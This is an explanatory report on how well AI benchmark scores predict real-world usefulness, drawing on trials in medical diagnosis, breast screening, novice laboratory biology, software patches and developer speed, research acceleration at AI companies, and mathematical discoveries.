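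*MedRoundsQA* (2026) found that models were still much worse than doctors at this kind of questioning. Resident physicians and language models questioned the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases, with up to 20 turns for each. The physicians diagnosed 48 per cent correctly and the models 27 per cent, and the physicians needed 40 per cent fewer turns. The gap might be different with real patients, because simulated patients predicted people's results poorly in the British study.

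OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer product for medical questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports its answers to 60 cases written by clinicians, each presented in 16 variations. ChatGPT Health recognised classic emergencies such as strokes, but for 52 per cent of all emergencies it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. When the account included friends or relatives who played down the symptoms, its recommendations in borderline cases changed significantly, usually towards less urgent care. No members of the public took part, so the test could not measure how many people would have followed the advice.

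Patients may also be unable to tell which model gives the best advice. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The physicians saw clear differences and rated ChatGPT's answers the most accurate and complete, whereas the laypeople gave all three models similarly high ratings. The result is only suggestive because there were so few raters.

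Clinicians know which facts matter and can judge a suggestion, so less of a model's ability should be lost when they use it, but the evidence is mixed. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

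Other trials have been more favourable. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' decisions about patient care. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) report a benefit for students in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*. How advice is presented can matter as much as its content. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians who received a model's advice on radiology cases did better overall than those who received none, but neither the model's standard output nor a list of possible diagnoses produced a significant gain by itself.

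All of these trials used written or simulated cases. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested a model with real patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. The staff were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. The researchers randomly assigned 52 of them to work with the model, which checked their notes during the consultation and warned of possible mistakes, and 51 to work without it. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

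The model improved the clinicians' paperwork. Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the consultations found that the odds of an appropriate diagnosis and an appropriate treatment plan were both about 1.7 times as high with the model. Its effect on patients was much less clear. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients with the model and 2.0 per cent without it. The two groups were spread unevenly over the clinics, and after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the model. The confidence interval runs from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher, or between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients. Because failure was so rare, even a very good model could not have lowered the rate by much.

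The experts in the trial reviewed 1,000 of the most serious warnings and judged the model's advice to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92 per cent of cases. The clinicians followed it completely in 20 per cent of cases, partly in 57 per cent and not at all in 23 per cent. The experts thought that the clinician's decision on how far to follow the advice was not justified in 72 per cent of cases. Medical training evidently does not prevent the second kind of loss in the British study, where the user does not adopt the model's good advice.

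### Breast screening in Sweden

In breast screening, by contrast, AI that did well on test images has also improved results in use. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, mentions a commercial system that outperformed 61 per cent of 101 radiologists on images from earlier studies. The Swedish trial used a program called Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the version in the trial gave its highest risk score to 87 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. It also gave that score to 45 per cent of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round, so it could add to what radiologists already noticed.

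*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The researchers randomly divided 105,934 women into two groups in 2021 and 2022, and the analysis covers all but 19 of them. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's images, the standard practice. In the other group, the program scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10 and one radiologist read the rest, with the program's findings available as support.

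| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which also reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent. The difference in sensitivity is statistically significant, but the difference in interval cancers is not, because the confidence interval for the ratio of 0.88 runs from 0.65 to 1.18, which includes 1. The upper limit of 1.18 was still low enough to meet the trial's main aim, which was to show that AI did not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20 per cent.

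Sensitivity is a proxy for what women gain from screening. It is the share of cancers found at screening out of those found at screening plus interval cancers, which appear between screenings. It therefore rises whenever radiologists find more cancers, even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000 women, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78 per cent, achieving roughly two-thirds of the improvement. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer appeared between screenings. Some of the remaining extra cancers may have surfaced after the next round if they had not been found, so earlier treatment could help, and some may never have caused harm.

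Large screening programmes elsewhere found similar gains, though without random assignment. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 examinations in Denmark, while false alarms fell. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection rose from 5.7 to 6.7.

Several features of the Swedish trial could explain why good test results carried over into use. The program received the same kind of image in the clinic as in the test, and no patient had to describe anything to it. Its users were radiologists, who could examine a suspicious area themselves and decide whether the program was right. Its score also determined whether a second radiologist would read the images, so the benefit from that step did not depend on anyone choosing to trust the program.

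A fixed task and trained readers may not be enough without the fixed workflow. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and did worse than the AI alone. The Swedish trial did not vary the three features separately, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

### Virology questions and laboratory work

In biology, the concern is that a model could help an untrained person do dangerous work. The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to solve practical problems in virology laboratories. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) describes it as a set of 322 questions, some with images. Virologists with internet access scored 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent, outperforming 94 per cent of the virologists.

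Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies every true one. Someone who guessed would be right about 6 per cent of the time with four statements and almost never with ten. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers tests of a newer model, describes the result as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from beginning to end.

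In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave questions from the test to ten people with no biology background, sometimes with access to language models and sometimes with only the internet. The table adds scores for virologists and o3, although the question sets were not identical.

| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 alone | 43.8% |
| Novices with models | 27.7% |
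| Virologists with the internet | 22.1% |
| Novices with the internet | 5.1% |

The models raised the novices' score more than fivefold, above the virologists' score, though the novices had up to 90 minutes for each question and the virologists at most 30. As in medicine, the models scored higher alone than when novices used them, both on this test and on most of the study's other biology tests. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, but a few participants had found its questions online.

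These novices only had to choose the right statements. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help novices do the work by hand. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 access to the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work without human guidance on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks.

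Four of the people with models (5.2 per cent) completed all three, compared with five of those without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The secondary results were better for the models. The group with models had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with models and 55.3 per cent without. Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, a statistically significant difference. The group with models also finished that task about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the data, they combined all five tasks in one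 statistical model and estimated that access to AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

### What the null result can show

The confidence interval, from 0.24 to 2.62, is compatible with models greatly hindering novices or helping them a great deal. At the upper end, models would raise the completion rate from 6.6 to about 17 per cent. The trial was too small to detect most effects because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial like this would have found a significant difference only 36 per cent of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence that models made no difference.

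The trial is much stronger evidence about the level of success than about how much models help. Beforehand, biology experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12 per cent of novices would complete the core tasks without models and 27 per cent with them. Four of the 77 novices with models did so, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13 per cent, far below the forecast of 27. However, the forecast implied that models would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's interval for that ratio. The forecasters clearly overestimated what novices with AI could do, but they may have been right about how much the AI would help.

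The pooled estimate allows a rough comparison with the virology questions, since both studies used models from about the same time. With models, novices scored more than five times as high on the questions, but were probably no more than 2.6 times as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task. This looks like a size error, with the written test exaggerating the difference that AI makes. The comparison is somewhat biased towards that conclusion, because a success rate that starts at 55 per cent, as it did for growing cells, cannot rise fivefold.

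The participants' inexperience explains only part of the gap. When the task was to choose pieces of DNA, the models themselves often gave wrong answers. Participants with models requested materials sooner than the others did, but they were no more likely to request the right ones. This is less surprising given that o3 had answered more than half of the virology questions incorrectly, even though it scored better than 94 per cent of virologists. A model can rank very high on a hard test and still be wrong most of the time.

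The written test also omits much of virologists' skill, which is manual and visual. Virologists score 22 per cent on it, but presumably most of them could do the basic laboratory work that nearly all the novices failed. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to put into words.

Other participants may not have known how to get the most from the models. All the participants had four hours of training in using language models, but 40 per cent of those with access never uploaded a picture of their work for advice. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, did no better at growing cells. Between the second week and the eighth, participants with access came to think the models less helpful, while those without access became more convinced that the models would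 have helped.

The trial's conditions were easier than real use in some ways and harder in others. The researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project through from start to finish. A novice working alone would have a harder job. But the models were the best of mid-2025, and two newer ones became available only in the last weeks. Later models probably make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, and users have had more time to learn how to work with them. Better answers would not by themselves improve a novice's manual skill, so it is hard to say how much the result would change.

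Luca Righetti, a senior researcher on the trial, discusses its implications for safety testing in a post for METR (2026). Until recently, AI companies could cite models' below-expert scores on biology tests as evidence that the risk was low. A test that overstates what novices can do with AI is acceptable for that purpose, because when the score is low, the real danger is probably even lower. Once models outperform the experts, a high score could mean serious danger or very little. Epoch AI found that most published multiple-choice tests of this kind had quickly approached saturation, though the Virology Capabilities Test was an exception at the time.

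Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year to check what benchmark scores mean, while companies continue to use benchmarks for each new model. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, compared with his estimates of $0.4 million for creating the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. He thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of skilled people, especially to run the operations, rather than the cost. A team of four worked on the trial for more than a year. Timing is also a problem, because companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. He also warns that trials can underestimate a model if participants are slow to learn how to use it, or if other companies later build tools that make it more useful. He therefore would not let a trial replace the other evidence, though he gives a trial more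 weight than a test score.

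## Passing software tests, merged code and time saved

The medical and laboratory trials compared test scores directly with what people achieved using the models. Software researchers have also measured stages in between. A change written by AI may pass automated tests, satisfy the project's maintainers, save the developer time and speed up the developer's company, but a gain at one stage can shrink or disappear at the next.

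### How SWE-bench Verified grades a patch

The best-known software test, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. In the procedure Epoch AI describes, the model receives a description of the problem, known as an issue, and the project's code as it stood before a human fixed it. The model must write a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The grading program applies the patch and runs two sets of tests, both of which the patch must pass. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and succeeded after it, so they check whether the patch solves the problem. The pass-to-pass tests succeeded both before and after, so they check whether the patch has broken anything else.

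Some of these tests are faulty. OpenAI explains that programmers wrote them to check one particular change, not to define what any good solution must do. If the task is to make an error message clearer, for example, a test that looks for the original programmer's exact wording will reject every other clear message. Tests that are too strict in this way make scores too low. Epoch AI once estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of tasks were incorrect, ambiguous or impossible.

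Contamination has the opposite effect. The projects are public, so a model may have read the original fix during training and can reproduce it from memory, which won't help it with a new bug. In February 2026, OpenAI argued that contamination and badly designed tests had made the benchmark a poor measure of progress at the frontier (Baker, 2026, *Passing tests are not enough*).

The benchmark was also saturated. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes models reaching that point in two years from scores in the low single digits. If a tenth of the tasks are flawed, even a perfect programmer might score only about 90 per cent. Near that ceiling, a lead of a point or two may come from memorised solutions or from luck with a faulty test.

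### What maintainers would accept

A project's maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into it, may still refuse a patch that passes the tests. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 patches written by AI. The patches addressed 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues and came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late 2025. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch into the main version of the program. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written it.

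To correct for reviewers' strictness, METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted would have a corrected rate of 50 per cent. METR also assumed maintainers would reject any patch that failed the automated tests. A small check supported this, since a valid patch had failed the tests for only one of 27 issues.

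The maintainers' scores averaged 35 percentage points below the automated ones before the correction and 24 points below after it (standard error 2.7). Even with the correction, maintainers would have declined to merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The automated score is therefore much too high as an estimate of the share of issues a model can resolve to the maintainers' satisfaction.

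Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches. Some patches passed the tests but had bugs or did not fix the problem. Some broke other code. Others worked but were badly written, for instance because they were too long or ignored the project's conventions. Maintainers care about code quality because somebody will have to read and change the code later, and tests do not measure how easy that will be. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude Opus 4 hardly improved on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in accepted patches, but many of its failures were less serious because the patches passed the tests and fell short only on quality.

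The conditions of the review could bias the gap either way. METR asked the maintainers not to penalise patches for lacking new tests, which favoured the AI. But some maintainers may have recognised the human patches, which were already part of their projects. If that made them more lenient, the 68 per cent is too high and the corrected gap is too wide.

METR concludes from the gap only that readers who take the score at face value may overestimate how useful the models are without feedback or more careful instructions. It doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, because each had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments from the maintainer and tries again. Better prompts might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. A patch that needs one more round of comments is still valuable, and METR suggests that a future study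 measure how long people and agents take to produce a finished patch.

The models in the study are also old. Many of Anthropic's staff thought that Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026. They were judging their own company's product without a blind review, but if they are even partly right, the share of patches rejected for quality should have fallen. Within the study, the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated ones, which would mean that the tests overstated how fast the models improved as well as how good they were. This evidence is weak, because the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR kept only the models that had been the best at their release.

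### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure expresses software ability as a length of time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people need for it, at which the model succeeds half the time. To find it, METR gives the model tasks that take people anything from a few seconds to many hours, and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

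Here t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a k of 1 succeeds on 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks, 50 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of four-hour tasks. Someone who needs the model to be right at least 80 per cent of the time can therefore use it only for tasks of 15 minutes or less.

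In the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, one of the researchers behind the measure gives examples of the tasks. Choosing which of several files probably contains a password takes seconds. Writing a short script to process a table of data takes an experienced person a few minutes. Repairing a neural network with scrambled internal word representations takes a machine-learning engineer about eight hours. METR calculates the human time for each task as the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so a task that takes three people 30, 60 and 120 minutes counts as one hour. METR leaves out failed attempts, so a task that most people fail can count as short if the few who solve it are quick.

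The name is easy to misread. Thomas Kwa, who co-led the work, published a response to some of the misreadings in January 2026, which METR's *Notes* lists. A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours, not to how long the model can work on its own. The model fails at half of these tasks, so it can't be trusted with a four-hour job. Nearly all the tasks involve programming, data analysis, machine learning or computer security, so the horizon does not carry over to other occupations. Rein says METR chose these fields partly because they matter most for the risks it studies and partly because a program can check the answers. He accepts the objection that developers have concentrated on the same fields, so the horizon overestimates what models can do elsewhere.

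By Anthropic's account, the horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. It used to double about every seven months and has more recently doubled about every four. The estimates have also become less precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's central figure was 4 hours 50 minutes, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from less than 2 hours to more than 20. The horizon has no maximum in principle, but for Claude Mythos Preview METR could say only that it was at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what its tasks could measure. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

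The merge study shows how much a model's horizon depends on the grading method. METR calculated two horizons for each model from the SWE-bench Verified tasks, one using the automated tests and one using the maintainers' decisions.

| Model | Horizon by automated tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
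| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tests overstate the horizon more than sixfold. With a doubling time of four months and a constant ratio, models would reach any given horizon about eleven months later by the maintainers' standard than by the tests. METR could not establish whether the ratio is constant.

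The tests may also put the models in the wrong order. GPT-5 ranks second of the five on the tests but level with the oldest model on the maintainers' decisions, which fits METR's finding that GPT-5's code quality was much weaker than that of Anthropic's models. The ranking is tentative because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, its human times are rough bands such as 15 minutes to an hour, and a horizon of 2 minutes is an extrapolation. METR considers only the large difference in level robust.

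### Developers with and without AI

Even an acceptable patch saves no time if prompting the model and checking its work take longer than writing the code. In early 2025, METR measured how AI affected working time in a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers. They supplied 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, from open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, although they had expected it to reduce their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had reduced it by about 20 per cent.

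This was an order error, because the developers believed they worked faster with AI than without it, while the measured times showed the opposite. Benchmark scores had also suggested that AI would speed up the work, since the best models of the time could complete 40 to 52 per cent of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR thinks the gap between automated grading and maintainers' standards makes the slowdown slightly less surprising.

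Counting lines of code would also have been misleading. Kwa (2026) reports that ten of the developers had tasks both with and without AI allowed, and that their finished work contained an estimated 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. At his rough central estimate of 1.83, and with the average slowdown of 19 per cent, lines written per hour would have risen by about half while tasks finished per hour fell by about a sixth. Similarly, padding a program with extra instructions can raise a processor's instructions per cycle while making the program take longer to run.

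The slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. Those who returned from the first trial took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 per cent less, but both confidence intervals included no effect. Some developers would not join because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those who did join said they had held back certain tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks and people that AI helped most, which randomisation could not correct, so its estimates of the time saved were probably too low. METR announced in February 2026 that it would change the design.

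Researchers have since had to rely on less direct evidence. A METR staff member used 5,305 transcripts of colleagues' sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to estimate an upper limit on the time saved. A survey by METR (2026) asked technical workers separately about speed and about value, meaning what they, their team or their leadership would find valuable. Kwa cites a METR survey of engineers and researchers in which the average self-reported gain was about twofold. In 2025, self-reports were wrong even about the direction of the effect, though inexperience with the tools explains at least part of this.

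Speed and value come apart because AI changes which tasks people do. In a note on this problem, METR (2026) shows that, under some simplifying assumptions,

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

Suppose a developer used to spend all day fixing bugs. AI halves the time needed to fix a bug, so the uplift on old tasks is 2. It also cuts the time to build a chart from ten hours to one. The developer now spends four hours a day on bug fixes that would once have taken eight, and four on charts that would have taken forty. Eight hours of work now replace 48, so the uplift on new tasks is 6. But the developer never thought a chart was worth ten hours, so the day's work has not become six times as valuable. The true gain is between 2 and 6.

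Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of errors. The supervising engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Probably no one would have spent four years on it, so counting four years saved would overstate what the company gained.

### Merged code as a throughput count

In the second quarter of 2026, contributors at Anthropic merged on average eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged as of May. This measure is further along than a passed test, because the code has actually entered the company's programs. But it counts lines, which are units of activity, much as instructions are for a processor:

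progress per day = lines merged per day ÷ lines needed per unit of progress

The second quantity can change when AI writes the code, and nobody knows how to measure it. Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in their own output, and Anthropic thinks the actual increase was somewhat lower.

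Kwa asked what the eightfold rise implies about the uplift of an individual researcher, if every new line is as useful as an old one. He assumed that output depends on code and on everything else a researcher does, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

The exponent β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa set it at one half, roughly the median answer of the people he asked. He also assumed that AI did not help with other work. If the amount of code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

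That formula fixes how easily code can substitute for other work, and the fixed value might be wrong. If extra code is of little use without extra thinking, an eightfold rise in code should be worth less. Kwa therefore repeated the calculation with a more general formula that lets the elasticity of substitution vary. This elasticity is low when researchers need both kinds of work in fairly fixed proportions and high when one can easily replace the other. He also let researchers divide their time in whatever way produced the most research.

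| Elasticity | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes with the elasticity, because two effects offset each other. At an elasticity of 2, researchers shift towards coding, which takes 83 per cent of their time instead of 50. They can then produce eight times the code with a coding speed-up of only 4.8 times. At an elasticity of 0.5, they shift from coding to other work, so producing eight times the code requires a speed-up of more than 23 times. The effects nearly cancel when the rise in code is close to e², or about 7.4 times, as it is here. If researchers needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even infinitely fast coding could only double the amount of code, so Kwa rules that case out.

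He then allowed for AI helping more with unimportant code than important code. In one version, researchers had split their coding time evenly between the two, and AI lets them write unimportant code 22.6 times as fast and important code 2.8 times as fast. The uplift in that version falls to 2.49, and it ranges from 2.33 to 2.66 across the cases he finds plausible.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that a line of code is worth as much as before. In the simplest model, the uplift exceeds 2 only if useful code has risen more than fourfold, so the argument fails if half of the new lines are padding. Dividing the eightfold rise by the 1.83 from the 2025 trial leaves a rise of 4.4 times, which gives an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08 after allowing for unimportant code. Kwa replies that output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times by mid-2026. AI was already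 writing most of the code in late 2025, so he thinks wordiness explains little of the later rise.

AI also makes it easy to write code of little value. Kwa's colleagues have produced things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of the links between a project's tasks. People may also enjoy working with agents and spend more time on it than the research needs. Nate Rush, one of those colleagues, thinks these problems together could reduce the real increase in code to about 2.5 times, which in the simplest model gives an uplift of only 1.6. Rush finds a twofold uplift plausible but objects to inferring it from a single metric.

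The result also depends on β, which Kwa set at one half while admitting substantial uncertainty about it. In the simplest model, an eightfold rise in code gives an uplift of 2 if researchers had spent a third of their time coding, and less if they had spent less. His central estimate for the effect of coding agents is about 2.5. Help with other work would raise that estimate, and a factor of only 1.3 there would take the simplest model's estimate from 2.83 to 3.22. On any of these estimates, the count of lines overstates the gain in research output severalfold, an error in the same direction as the one in the merge study.

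### From faster researchers to faster progress

A company's progress speeds up less than its researchers do, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa cites Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb that the speed-up of research is the speed-up of labour to the power 0.55, multiplied by the growth in compute to the power 0.45. With compute fixed, a labour uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. This may explain why Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI's contribution was well short of doubling its overall progress, even though Kwa put the uplift of its researchers above two a few months later.

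Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck once people were merging so much code. Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, gives the limit on how much faster a whole project can go when only one part of it speeds up. If coding took 30 per cent of a project's time and AI reduced that to nothing, the project could go at most 1.43 times as fast, because the other 70 per cent of the work would still have to be done.

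METR spent 11 weeks examining the pace of AI progress at Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous rate. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the analyst treats the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to help from AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025.

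Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The twofold figure also rests largely on benchmark results, which come from tasks with clear answers. If models are improving faster at passing tests than at producing work people accept, as the merge study weakly suggests, the real acceleration is smaller.

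By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development at Google DeepMind. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, and AI was writing most of the company's production code, but people remained involved.

The share of code that AI writes is an even weaker guide to progress than the amount of code, because it can rise from zero to nearly 100% while a company's output stays the same. Anyone who took DeepMind's share as a sign of acceleration would have greatly overestimated the change in pace, since the measured change was too small to be significant. The contrast with Anthropic is harder to interpret, because the two companies may really differ or may have used different indexes, periods and standards for significance. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) avoids relying on one count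 by reporting lines of code changed alongside research experiments and the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

DeepMind's position may also have changed. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in late November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The two statements can both be true, because AI's help could be large and still leave the pace unchanged if progress would otherwise have slowed. Several weeks of work with stronger models also separated the report from the interview. Kavukcuoglu linked AI's help to a faster launch schedule too, but a company can release models more often without improving them faster.

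## Mathematics and security tests and what models went on to discover

In medicine, laboratory work and software, test scores mostly overstated how useful people found models. Tests are most likely to have understated models' usefulness in mathematics and computer security. In 2026 models settled conjectures that mathematicians had been unable to settle for decades, and helped find a large number of unknown flaws in widely used software.

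### FrontierMath before autumn 2026

FrontierMath is a set of original problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Tiers 1 to 3 contain 295 problems and Tier 4 contains 43 exceptionally difficult ones. Each problem has a definite answer, often a whole number, which a program compares with the key. The model can run code, but it has one attempt and at most a million tokens. Epoch AI keeps all but 12 of the problems private, although OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has access to some of them.

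| Model | Problems | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (October 2025) | Tiers 1–3 | 29% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4, original version | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | Tier 4, corrected version | about 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Tier 4, corrected version | 88% |

The GPT-5 score comes from Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), and the last two come from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The Decoder also reported GPT-5.2 Pro's score, which included four problems no model had solved before. In June 2026 Epoch AI dealt with errors in 42 per cent of the problems. Correct answers are marked wrong when the answer key is wrong, so the earlier scores were probably too low, and the corrections may account for some of the rise.

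### Conjectures that models settled

The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about 2n pairs. Paul Erdős, who posed the problem in 1946, got slightly more by rescaling the grid and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The model constructed arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for a fixed δ above zero, and the mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014. OpenAI had not trained the model specially for mathematics and was trying it on a collection of Erdős's problems that included this one.

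In October OpenAI released a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) places the proof in the same collection of machine-generated mathematics as a result on multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The schoolbook method needs about n³ operations to multiply two n-by-n matrices, and mathematicians had looked for the lowest possible exponent since the 1960s. They had reached 2.3755 by 1990, but six improvements after 2010 lowered it by only 0.0024 in total. OpenAI's October method lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25, a reduction about fifty times as large as those six combined. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explained the method for other researchers the same month. On 24 November OpenAI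 released a proof that no method can have a lower exponent, which refuted the long-standing conjecture that the exponent is 2.

A careful reader of the scores in early 2026 would have expected less than the May result. GPT-5.2 Pro failed more than two-thirds of the Tier 4 problems, even though each already had a known answer. In January, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* did predict that AI would probably soon solve problems no human had solved. But in April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) judged that no single AI result was a world-beating breakthrough, though some matched work in professional journals. It was therefore reasonable to forecast minor discoveries, but not the resolution of one of the best-known conjectures in geometry. Some of the surprise is unrelated to the test, because the published scores were for released models and the discovery came from an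 unreleased one. Wood, a mathematician interviewed in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, thought the result should surprise anyone who had not been using the latest models.
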